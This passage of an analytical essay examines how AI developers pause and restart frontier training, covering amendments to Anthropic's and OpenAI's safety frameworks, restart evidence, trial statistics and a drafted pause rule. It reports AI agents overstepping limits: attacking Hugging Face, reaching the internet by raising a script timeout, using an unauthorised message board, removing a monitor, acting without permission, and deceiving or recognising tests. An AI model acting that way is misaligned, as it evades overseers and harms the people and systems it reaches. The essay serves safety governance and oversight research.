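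The two versions also differ when progress is slowing for other reasons. If the index would have risen by only 5 points without AI, and AI keeps the rise at 10, the rate has doubled under the April comparison but not under the July one. Anthropic's decision not to count such cases makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, because the slowdown could keep cancelling out the help from AI. But the July version also requires further acceleration to seem "likely", whereas the April version required only that the trend "could lead" to it.

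The July wording took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later thought might plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic says the change came out of discussion of difficult cases, and that may be the whole explanation. A rule against loosening a threshold when a model is near it would have protected the public from the risk, and would also have spared Anthropic the suspicion that it changed the wording because its models were close to the threshold.

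### Old words, new readings

In its 2024 review, Anthropic also disclosed that staff had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy with tasks they considered better. The company later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, and it resolved the ambiguity in the next version. Outsiders would have had no reason to look for the problem if the company had not reported it.

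A dispute over the word "insiders" shows how interpretation can change what a rule covers. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critic argued that the policy still required protection against staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the large cloud companies whose data centres Anthropic uses. Anthropic's side replied that the May 2025 footnote, which excludes "insiders", had put this threat out of scope. The critic thought the word could only mean Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors.

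Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and aim to clarify the text in the next update. Version 3.4 keeps the officer's power to interpret the policy but drops the aim of clarifying ambiguous text. Anthropic does not promise in either version to publish a ruling when it makes one.

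A published ruling from OpenAI would likewise have told outsiders whether its "cannot rule out" finding about Astra set off the halt clause.

### When the public finds out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish an amendment before it took effect. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has allowed itself to publish amendments on the day they take effect. Either way, the public may get no useful notice of a change, but it can find out which rule is in force.

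OpenAI's governance framework allows more delay, giving the company 30 days after a material change to publish it with a justification. OpenAI's safety leaders, lawyers and executives can all propose changes, and its legal department oversees the process. The company presents material changes "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but the framework doesn't say that either body must approve them.

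Both of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 lasted less than 30 days. Under this procedure, a company could loosen its restart criteria on the first day of such a pause, resume work two weeks later and publish the new criteria two weeks after that. If anyone accused it of breaking the old criteria, it could reply that they no longer applied when work resumed.

The 30-day period appears to come from California's Senate Bill 53, which gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change to their framework and a justification for it. OpenAI also commits to assessing its framework at least once a year, both under the Californian law and under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. It promises that if it finds it hasn't followed the Code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct this. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention needing a regulator's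 approval before making a change.

These duties may not apply to the companies' best-known promises, because OpenAI's halt clause is outside its governance framework. Anthropic likewise says that where requirements such as SB 53's differ from its policy, it handles them in separate compliance documents.

OpenAI last rewrote the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised its clearer risk categories, while Steven Adler objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He was happy overall to see the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The new version also moved the risk of mass persuasion from the framework to other company policies, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

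OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the further rewrite that Axios reported in August 2026. This means it designated Astra as Critical while it was revising the document that defines Critical and sets the required response. The rewrite could add the security controls missing for that level, but it could also weaken the halt clause, and outsiders can't judge this until they see the text.

### A rival's release as a reason to loosen

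OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards without an amendment if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes the four conditions that OpenAI attached when it announced this in April 2025. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

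Anthropic's old exception applied when a competitor was about to pass a threshold, which would have been hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's exception requires a release, which anyone can see. The public acknowledgement is also valuable, though the quoted conditions set no deadline for it.

The remaining conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival's safeguards stop 50 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 99 percent to stopping 51 percent and still be more protective. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, almost any further release adds less to the total risk than it would have before, so the condition on overall risk is easier to meet when OpenAI would want to use the clause.

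The clause would be safer if it limited the adjustments the company could make. It could set a minimum level of protection that applies whatever rivals do, and end any adjustment after 60 days unless an outside reviewer renewed it. It should also apply only to harms that the rival's system makes possible. A competitor's careless release may reduce the benefit of restricting help with cyberattacks, but it does not affect whether OpenAI's own agents can escape from a training run.

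### Notice before loosening

A notice period would require the developer to announce a change some months before it took effect. With 90 days' notice, the footnote on insiders that Anthropic adopted on May 14, 2025 would have applied from August 12. Claude Opus 4 would still have been subject to the old standard at release. Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, postpone the release, or use the interim measures its policy already allowed, provided they gave the same level of assurance.

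One objection to a 90-day wait is that the technology changes too quickly for it. Anthropic published four amendments in the 134 days after February 24, 2026, about one every five weeks. If each had required a 90-day wait, several would have been pending at any time, and staff would have struggled to know which version to prepare for. A developer might also need to close a dangerous gap immediately.

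Requiring notice only for loosening a rule would largely remove both difficulties. A company could still tighten its rule immediately. Delaying a justified loosening has some drawbacks, but the company can reduce them by proposing changes before it needs them. If it first discovers a week before a release that a standard is too strict, other people have good reason to want a closer look.

### Approval from someone else

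It makes more sense to require an outsider's approval only for changes that loosen a pause rule, because approving every edit would be slow and would discourage companies from improving their rules. Deciding which changes loosen the rule is difficult, since companies tend to describe their amendments as clarifications.

A change should count as a loosening if any model or event would have required a pause, a test or a stronger safeguard under the old text but not under the new one, even if the change tightens something else. Five of the six changes in the table would need approval under this test. Whether the April 2026 change would need it depends on which baseline it is compared with. When the answer is unclear, the company should have to seek approval. The approver should consider each item separately, so that the company can't trade a new threshold for the removal of an old one.

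An approver could be too cautious, too friendly to the company or wrong. For example, it might keep the trigger for autonomous replication long after it was clear that the ability was harmless at that level. The rule could require the approver to give a written decision, with reasons, within 30 days and let the company submit new evidence after a refusal. If the approver missed the deadline, the old text would stay in force, so that a company couldn't loosen its rule by overwhelming the approver with paperwork.

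Anthropic could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over loosening a pause rule. The company must already consult the Trust on amendments but doesn't have to follow its advice, so the formal change would be small. However, the Trust isn't fully independent of Anthropic, and people who distrust the company would find a veto held by an outside evaluator or a regulator more convincing.

### No loosening near the trigger

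A developer is most tempted to loosen a pause rule when a model is about to trip it or just has. The rule could therefore forbid loosening during a pause or once a score is close to the trigger. In the invented example, "close" might mean 6 networks out of 40.

People often discover a rule's mistakes only when they apply it. If three of the simulated networks turn out to have had no passwords, the score of 8 means little, and it would be absurd to stay paused until someone was allowed to correct the test. A freeze on changing the rule could also become permanent if frontier models are always close to some threshold.

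An exception could let an outside approver lift the freeze if the test was demonstrably broken, much as the NRC, but not a plant's operator, can relax a rule that is keeping a reactor shut. The freeze should also cover only the threshold in question, so that a high cyber score doesn't prevent changes to the rules on biology.

A developer could avoid most arguments about what counts as close to a trigger by judging each model under the rule in force when its training began. Any loosening would then apply only to later models. Developers would have to keep track of several versions of the rule, but they already do this with software. They might relabel an old model as a new one to get the looser rule, so a model built on existing weights should stay under the rule that applied to those weights.

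### A log of interpretations

Stricter rules on amending a trigger will make companies more tempted to reinterpret it instead. A company that needs outside approval to raise its trigger from 8 networks to 12 can still narrow the meaning of "taken over" in an internal meeting. Reinterpretation therefore needs limits similar to those on amendments.

The developer could publish a log of every ruling on whether a trigger has occurred, what must stop, or whether a restart condition has been met. Each entry would give the question, the answer, the reasons, the date and who decided. A ruling would bind the company in later cases, and one that allowed work to continue would need the same approval as an amendment that loosens the rule. If Anthropic had kept such a log, people in the dispute about insiders would have had a dated definition to refer to from the start.

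Staff make too many small judgements every day to publish them all, and publishing some would reveal security weaknesses. Limiting the log to rulings that affect a pause would keep it short. The company could publish the question and the answer for each ruling and give any sensitive details to the approver. Lawyers might respond by drafting vaguer rulings, but readers would still learn that someone had found the text unclear.

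A company could still abolish these limits by amending the clause that contains them. Anthropic made a small change of this kind when it went from requiring publication before the effective date to requiring it on or before that date. Changes to the procedure for loosening a rule should therefore have to follow that same procedure. A determined board could probably repeal it anyway, since these documents are voluntary. The company could make repeal harder by putting the limits in a contract with its evaluator, or in the framework it files under SB 53. Changing that framework without the promised notice might count as a violation, though no court appears to have tested this.

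## What a developer must show before it restarts

A company that can't loosen its trigger can still end a pause early by accepting weak evidence that it has fixed the problem. Before work resumes, it should have to answer five questions:

1. Did it find the cause?
2. Did it repair the cause?
3. Would the repair have stopped the original event?
4. Do similar faults exist elsewhere?
5. Is the model itself safe enough for this work?

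Suppose an agent in an RL run finds a password that an engineer left in a shared folder and uses it to read another team's files. The developer needs to find out why the agent tried to get in, as well as how it did. Deleting the password from the folder doesn't address why the agent tried, and it might not have kept the agent out, because the same password could have been in an old log. To test whether the deletion would have worked, the developer can put the same version of the model back in the same situation with the password removed from the folder. It should repeat the test many times, because a model may behave differently on each run.

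The developer should then search its other folders for passwords and its records for agents that used them. A model that used one stolen password may use another, so the developer has to measure how often the model still tries to use one.

Companies have the most reason to cut short the search for similar faults, because it has no natural end and every fault they find lengthens the pause. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, fixing only the faults behind that attack could have left many others in place.

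### Incidents, capabilities and failed safeguards

The answers depend on why the developer paused.

| Question | After an incident | After a model reaches a capability threshold | After a safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause found? | Establish how the model did it and why it tried | Check that the test wasn't faulty | Establish why the safeguard failed and for how long |
| Cause repaired? | Close the gap, and retrain or abandon the model | The ability remains, so strengthen the safeguards | Restore or replace the safeguard |
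| Would the repair have worked? | Replay the incident | Attack the new safeguards | Recreate the failure deliberately |
| Similar faults elsewhere? | Check other environments and past records | Test related models for the same ability | Check other safeguards that could fail the same way |
| Model safe enough? | Measure how often it still misbehaves | Estimate the risk that remains with the new safeguards | Check what it did while the safeguard was down |

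After an incident, a developer has a fault to repair, but after a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer has to change the safeguards, because the model will be just as capable after the pause. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then make sure that consumers can't easily get that help. It could try to train the ability out of the model, but a lower test score afterwards might only mean that the ability was hidden rather than removed.

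On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed a restart criterion of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future*, which recommends that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is sensible because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. A developer could measure monitorability by instructing a model to misbehave in 1,000 test tasks and counting how often monitors catch it, but OpenAI doesn't propose a pass mark.

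OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies. It adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell whether a model had reached a threshold.

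Repairing a failed safeguard may be as simple as switching it back on, but finding out what happened while it was off takes more work. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, were off for eleven months on some contractors' chats. Switching them on protected later chats but couldn't show whether anyone had already obtained dangerous help.

InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. A delay like this, with no trigger, can end on its planned date, but reaching that date isn't evidence that anything has become safer.

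### Arguing that a run is safe

A developer's answers need to form an argument for resuming. Companies in aviation and nuclear power present such arguments as safety cases, which divide the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and give evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts training and fine-tuning as development, and says safety cases can also inform decisions about internal deployment.

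Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers typically use in AI safety cases. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the dangerous ability. In a control argument, it claims that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability. In an alignment argument, it claims that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Each type of trigger undermines a different argument. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to cause serious harm and has to rely on control or alignment. A failed safeguard weakens the control argument. An escape such as the one at OpenAI in September weakens both the control and alignment arguments, because the agent tried to get out and succeeded.

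Writing out the argument helps reviewers find its weakest assumption. Suppose a developer estimates that a model tries to escape in 1 task out of 100, that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and that the monitors miss 1 successful escape in 20. Multiplying these gives one unnoticed escape in 2 million tasks, or a 39 percent chance of at least one in a run of a million tasks. But if the flaw that lets the model escape also lets it switch off the monitors, they will miss every escape, and the same run would have about 10 unnoticed escapes. A reviewer who saw only the three test results could easily overlook this possibility.

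*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases written for frontier AI so far for departing from established methods of safety assurance. Safety cases for training are particularly difficult because the model changes throughout the run. An engineer who argues that an aircraft is safe can inspect the finished design, but a case for resuming an RL run is partly about a model that doesn't exist yet. The people who write a safety case also usually want their project approved, which gives them a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. A company could counter this by paying a separate team to write the strongest case against restarting.

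### OpenAI's September proposal

On September 28, 2026, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier RL run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documents should ideally amount to safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

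The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines in three areas:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean their training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions from them. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further work.
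- **Containment.** Developers should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the isolated environments, and also attack every service that a model could reach during training.
- **Monitoring.** Live monitors should catch as much misbehaviour as possible, and developers should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data it generated or grades it gave. This helps them check for similar faults elsewhere. If a model that cheats has graded another model's work for a month, shutting down the grader doesn't remove its influence on the other model.

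The guidelines also say a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Read literally, this rule wouldn't have stopped the September escape. A person started reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August is stricter because acknowledging an alert doesn't satisfy it.

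The proposal covers only RL training, although OpenAI's long-horizon model had misbehaved during internal use. In November OpenAI announced it had introduced safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put the company "miles ahead" of where it was.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

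A safety case for restarting will often rely on a long series of tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule used earlier, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. At that rate, a model that runs a million times a day would still fail about 100 times a day. To show that it would fail no more than once a day, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials.

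A test that allows no failures will also reject many models that meet the standard. If a model's true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. The developer can allow a few failures if it runs more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 passes |
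|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |

Before testing begins, the developer must choose how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans to allow none, sees one in the first 30,000 trials, and then extends the test to 47,400. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

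These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 trials consist of 100 tasks with 300 attempts at each, a model that behaves well on a task once will probably do so again, so the repeats add little information. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 970 independent ones, and a clean record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 320. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean record because there are no failures to compare. It is therefore safer to use more tasks with fewer attempts at each.

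The evidence is weaker still if the model recognises tests. If it recognises 80 percent of them and always behaves well when it does, only 6,000 of the 30,000 trials are informative, and the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record provides no evidence about real use. The thresholds that OpenAI proposed for test recognition could reduce this problem. If a developer relied only on tests that the model recognised at most 10 percent of the time, at least 27,000 of 30,000 trials would be informative, and the limit would be at most 1 in 9,000. But the developer would have to detect recognition that doesn't appear in the model's reasoning.

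Training against the test is a third way to get a misleading result. After its long-horizon model misbehaved, OpenAI built new evaluations based on what it learned from the failures. These help guide a repair, but if engineers adjust a model until it passes them, a perfect score may show only that the model has learned those cases.

### A stricter bar and fresh tests

Alaga and Schuett proposed a stricter threshold for restarting than for stopping, which keeps chance variation from ending a pause. A stricter threshold also makes sense because a developer has more reason for suspicion after an alarm than before it. The earlier test detects 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 95 percent of safe ones. If 5 percent of models are dangerous, one that passes has about a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous.

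If an incident has raised the probability of danger to 50 percent, the same pass lowers it to 9.5 percent. A second independent pass lowers it to 1.1 percent, and a third to 0.1 percent. A developer that pauses when the probability is above 1 percent should therefore require three passes after the incident, even though one was enough before.

The restart tests also need to be new to the engineers who made the repair. An outside evaluator could write 200 tasks related to the incident, give the engineers 100 and keep the other 100 secret. If the model fails the secret tasks and the engineers learn why, the evaluator has to write new ones. Replacing the tasks is expensive, and it gives the engineers a reason to test thoroughly before they ask to restart.

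Attackers who test the system should know as much as possible about it. Before the October restart, OpenAI's researchers gave their attacking agents code and hints, according to Exame. A defence that withstands attackers with inside information will probably also withstand a model that has to find the same weaknesses on its own.

### Returning in stages

Even good tests can miss a fault, so a developer should resume with a small number of runs and add more only while nothing goes wrong. If a model still misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a developer that immediately resumes a million runs a day can expect 1,000 failures on the first day. If it allows only 1,000 runs at first, it has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and it is almost certain to see one in a second stage of 10,000 runs. This depends on monitors that can detect the failures, so the developer should also plant simulated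 failures to test them.

At any stage, a new failure should stop the work automatically. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system OpenAI has built that could enforce this. OpenAI requires every research job that runs agents to have an approved safety case. Each job gets an ID from a central service called Control Room, and the software that runs the model checks this ID whenever the job requests output. Control Room cuts off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop the job. If Control Room fails, every job loses access, much as a reactor shuts down when its protection system loses power.

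At a million runs a day, about 400 runs would start in those 35 seconds, and a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs would probably not misbehave in any of them. But the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem and decide to stop. In September OpenAI's monitors took up to 15 minutes to flag the agent's behaviour, and the August rule allows another 30 minutes for review. About 31,000 runs would start in those 45 minutes, and the model would misbehave in roughly 31 of them. During a staged return, an alert should therefore stop the job before staff investigate. False alarms disrupt less at this stage because little work is running.

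The stop should also suspend the safety case. Otherwise, a researcher might be able to request a new ID and restart the same work.

The evidence a developer needs will change from stage to stage. A restart of training could depend mostly on containment tests, as OpenAI's did in October, but those tests wouldn't justify giving the model access to employees' computers.

An RL run also changes the model, so a clean record from the day of the restart gradually goes out of date. The developer should repeat the tests at each stage on the current checkpoint. If it reuses tasks it trained the model on, the results will look better than they should.

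### Who decides, and what if the answer is no

The team that wants to resume shouldn't judge its own evidence. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior people, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and each can veto the run. This is clearer than most companies' published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that these often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. IT之家 reports that the research managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to prevent accidents, but it may discourage them from reporting that their safety case was wrong.

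After a minor interruption, the person doing the work can reasonably decide whether to resume. In the long-running sessions that OpenAI restored in July, a monitor can pause the model, and the user can continue if the alarm was false. This would be a poor way to restart a frontier training run, because the person deciding wants the result. The reviewers in OpenAI's guidelines all work for the company. An outside evaluator with a veto would be closer to how the FDA and the NRC control restarts.

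Companies would more readily accept an outsider's veto if their competitors faced the same standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. The body could set common pass marks, though its founding companies would have an interest in keeping them low.

The rule should cover the possibility that a developer never meets its restart criteria. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard", but this promise doesn't specify what happens to the model. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's release but hopes to train future models from the same base model.

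Reusing GPT-6.1 Astra's base model is sensible if the later reinforcement learning caused the faults. If they came from the base model, they may return, so any model built on it should have to meet the criteria that Astra failed. A rule could give the developer six months to meet the criteria and, if it fails, require it to abandon the run or apply for an extension. The work should never resume by default when the deadline passes, and an abandoned model still needs protection from theft unless the developer deletes it.

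### Evidence that nobody can specify in advance

A developer could object that it can't write restart criteria before it knows what will go wrong. In the spring of 2026, nobody would have thought to require proof that an agent couldn't reach a chatbot through a gap in DNS filtering. A detailed list written then would have included many irrelevant tests and missed the important one. While the NRC kept Davis-Besse shut, it had to revise its checklist three times.

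This is a good argument against setting every test in advance, but the developer can still set the questions, the standard and who judges the results. The rule could say that an outside evaluator must be satisfied on all five questions, and that the evidence must support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. In the first week of a pause, the evaluator would decide what counts as a failure and choose the tests. It would deposit a dated copy of these choices before the engineers reported any results. If the engineers found another fault later, the evaluator could add a test, but it would have to publish a reason for removing one.

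The evaluator would still have wide discretion, and a lenient one could define failure so narrowly that almost any model would pass. OpenAI concedes that applying shared standards will require "some degree of judgment". Some faults won't fit a numerical standard. For example, if nobody can explain why a model removed its own monitor, no number of clean trials would reveal the cause. The evaluator would then have to decide whether stronger safeguards can make up for not knowing the cause, and give its reasons in writing before the work resumes.

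## A pause and restart rule drafted from the cases

The table compares the cases on six points that any pause rule has to settle.

| Case | Trigger | Fixed beforehand? | What stops | Who can check | Who may change the rule | Who permits the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | A result past a statistical boundary, or signs of harm | Yes, though usually as advice | Enrolment, and often the treatment | The monitoring committee and the FDA | The sponsor, without seeing the comparison | The sponsor, or the FDA after a clinical hold |
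| Nuclear reactors | A reading past a setpoint, or broken protective equipment | Yes | The reactor | NRC inspectors | The NRC, or the operator for small changes | The operator, or the NRC in serious cases |
| Anthropic's current policy | Findings about its own model and its competitors | Partly | Work "as needed" | Evaluators, with the access Anthropic grants | Anthropic's board | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Break-ins by its models during tests | No | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL | METR, afterwards | Anthropic | Anthropic |
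| OpenAI, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, and Astra's possible Critical ability | Only for Astra, in words | Research with tools, then RL on models meant for release | METR and Redwood, in part | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent reaching the internet | Only for the affected run | RL and internal use of frontier models | No outsider that OpenAI has named | OpenAI | OpenAI |
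| Coordinated pausing | A failed test at any member | Yes | Similar models at every member | An auditor, in most versions | The members or lawmakers | The members, an auditor or a regulator |
| MIRI draft treaty | A training run above a compute cap | Yes | Large training runs | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States and China, by consensus |

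In almost every case, work restarts because someone decides it may, even if the alarming reading has already gone away. The exception is Anthropic's current policy, under which a delay can also end because a competitor has caught up. The cases differ most in who makes the decision. A drug company or reactor operator can restart on its own after a minor stop but needs a regulator's permission after a serious one. Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves every time. They also mostly waited until something had gone wrong before choosing what to stop, while investigators, reactor engineers and treaty drafters choose beforehand.

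### The draft

The illustrative rule below combines parts from most of these cases. The developer, its numbers and Calder, an outside evaluator, are invented.

> **Early warning.** Every four weeks, and whenever RL compute doubles, we test our most capable model on 40 simulated company networks (ten attempts at each, refusal training removed). If it takes over at least four, we repeat the test on new networks within seven days.
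>
> **Capability.** If the model takes over at least eight networks in either test, we pause it within 24 hours, along with every model that scores as high.
>
> **Incident.** If data passes between an agent and any system outside its permitted list, we stop the run within 30 minutes of the first alert or report, unless we have shown it to be false. We pause the model within 24 hours, along with every model that scores as high on the networks.
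>
> **Scope.** A pause stops RL and all other work in which the model can run code or contact another system. Pre-training, repairs, monitoring, and safety tests in environments Calder has inspected may continue. Customers may also keep using released models that haven't reached the capability trigger.
>
> **Missing measurements.** If a test result is seven days late, we treat it as a score of eight networks. If a run lacks working monitoring, we restore the monitoring or stop the run within an hour.
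>
> **Notice.** We tell Calder within 24 hours of any trigger and give it our test records and job logs. Calder may publish its findings without our approval.
>
> **Changes.** We may tighten this rule at any time. We may loosen it only with Calder's consent and 90 days' public notice, and the change never applies to a current pause or a model already in training. Calder settles unclear wording and may correct a faulty test at once.
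>
> **Restart.** Calder publishes the restart tests within a week of the pause. We resume once it confirms in writing that we have repaired the cause or compensated for it, searched for similar faults, and shown with 95 percent confidence that violations occur in under 1 in 10,000 tasks. We run 1 percent of normal work for a week, then 10 percent for another week. We stop the work if any new violation occurs. Calder sets the next capability trigger.

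### What each clause settles

If a model takes control of six networks, its developer will call that comfortably below eight and its critics will call it close. The early-warning clause requires the developer to test again, so the two sides don't have to agree. Suppose a model has an independent 20 percent chance of taking control of each network, so that it averages eight. It will score below eight by chance in 44 percent of single tests. The repeat test lowers the chance of missing it to 21 percent. It also causes a few more false alarms. A weaker model that averages four networks will trigger an unnecessary pause 6.4 percent of the time, up from 4.2 percent. The planned second look comes from clinical trials. Someone still has to judge whether the simulated networks resemble real ones.

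The capability clause uses a number, eight, where OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability uses words such as "many", though the choice of eight is still a judgement. The deadline starts when a model gets the score, so a developer wouldn't gain the 25 days that passed between OpenAI's first announcement about Astra and Astra's formal designation. The clause covers "every model that scores as high", which is more precise than the "similar" models in the coordinated pausing scheme.

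Without precise wording, a developer could argue about when an escape began. In the September incident, the agent's first questions to the outside chatbot timed out. It got an answer only after it raised its script's timeout from 6 to 19 seconds, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). The incident clause counts data sent in either direction, because an unanswered question could still carry a stolen password out of the company. The 30 minutes and the burden of proof come from OpenAI's August procedure. The developer still decides how sensitive its detectors are and which systems belong on the permitted list.

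OpenAI paused inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" in September, which left outsiders unsure what had stopped. The scope clause instead covers work in which the model can run code or contact another system, similar to the line OpenAI drew in July when it had to stop work quickly. The clause expressly allows pre-training, since a model that is only learning to predict text takes no actions. A critic could object that the developer might then use the pause to build a more capable base model.

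The exemption for customers follows OpenAI's practice in August. Revenue is not the only reason for it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI notes that the models involved lacked the cyber safeguards, instructions and automatic review that it uses in its products. An incident in research may therefore be weak evidence about the products. But if a released model has the same fault, somebody has to notice and extend the pause to it.

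The clause on missing measurements applies the reactor rule about broken sensors to AI training runs, whether their monitoring fails or never existed. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had an hour to either start monitoring or stop the 6 to 25 percent of agent traffic that METR estimated was unmonitored. According to CNA, that estimate covered models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. Calder would have to judge whether a monitor that is switched on but misses most violations counts as "working".

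OpenAI has shown that a company can give notice within 24 hours. It informed Hugging Face on July 20, the day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, and told the public on July 21. Under the notice clause, Calder decides which details could help attackers and should stay private until someone fixes the flaw.

Under the changes clause, OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which Axios reported in August, could have added security controls immediately but couldn't have weakened the halt clause for Astra. Calder would still have to judge whether a particular edit loosens the rule or only clarifies it.

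The restart clause orders its steps much as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model. But in the draft, an outsider sets the tests and publishes them first, so the developer can't add a word like "trivially" after seeing the results. The option to compensate for a cause instead of repairing it comes from the new reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Calder has to decide when compensation is good enough and what counts as a violation.

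The draft's last sentence deals with a problem specific to capability triggers. A model that takes over ten networks will still be able to do so after its developer has strengthened the safeguards. Without a new trigger, every later four-weekly test would cause another pause. Calder might set the new trigger at 16, or choose harder networks.

### July and August 2026 under the draft

The draft might have stopped the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack before the attack began. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring didn't cover all training and inference with tools. If the evaluation was unmonitored, the draft would have required the company to add monitoring or stop within an hour. It seems plausible that the evaluation was unmonitored, since the agents had been using an unauthorised message board for months without employees noticing. But monitors may have been running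 and missed the board, in which case this requirement would have had no effect.

The attack itself would have triggered the incident clause. OpenAI's technical report says that before July 20, or earlier that day, staff had found credentials during their investigation and asked Hugging Face to replace them. The draft's 30-minute clock starts at the first alert or report, so it would have started by the time staff made that request.

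OpenAI then did much of what the draft requires. The draft would have made more difference to the restart. OpenAI made the decision to resume itself, and it restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", before any outsider had published tests for it. The outside groups working with OpenAI might have published such tests. In a July 29 update to its first announcement of the attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its account of what the models had done, and with METR and Redwood to assess the models' behaviour.

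OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, the same day as METR and Redwood's separate investigation. By then the two-week RL pause had apparently been over for at least eight days. Calder could have read the evidence privately before publication, but if it had needed the finished reports, the draft rule would have kept RL on the latest models paused until late August.

It is harder to say when Astra would have reached the capability trigger, because nobody has run the invented test on it. Astra could take full control of a well-protected operating system, so with its refusal training removed, it would probably have taken over at least eight simulated networks. It may have been able to do this well before August 7, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have been able to do it first.

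If the trigger had first been reached on August 7, OpenAI would have had until August 8 to stop all RL on Astra and all use of it with tools, apart from safety tests in inspected environments. In reality, the company paused only part of that work. Under the draft, its largest run, which it restarted on August 28, could not have reached full size before September 11, and then only with Calder's confirmation.

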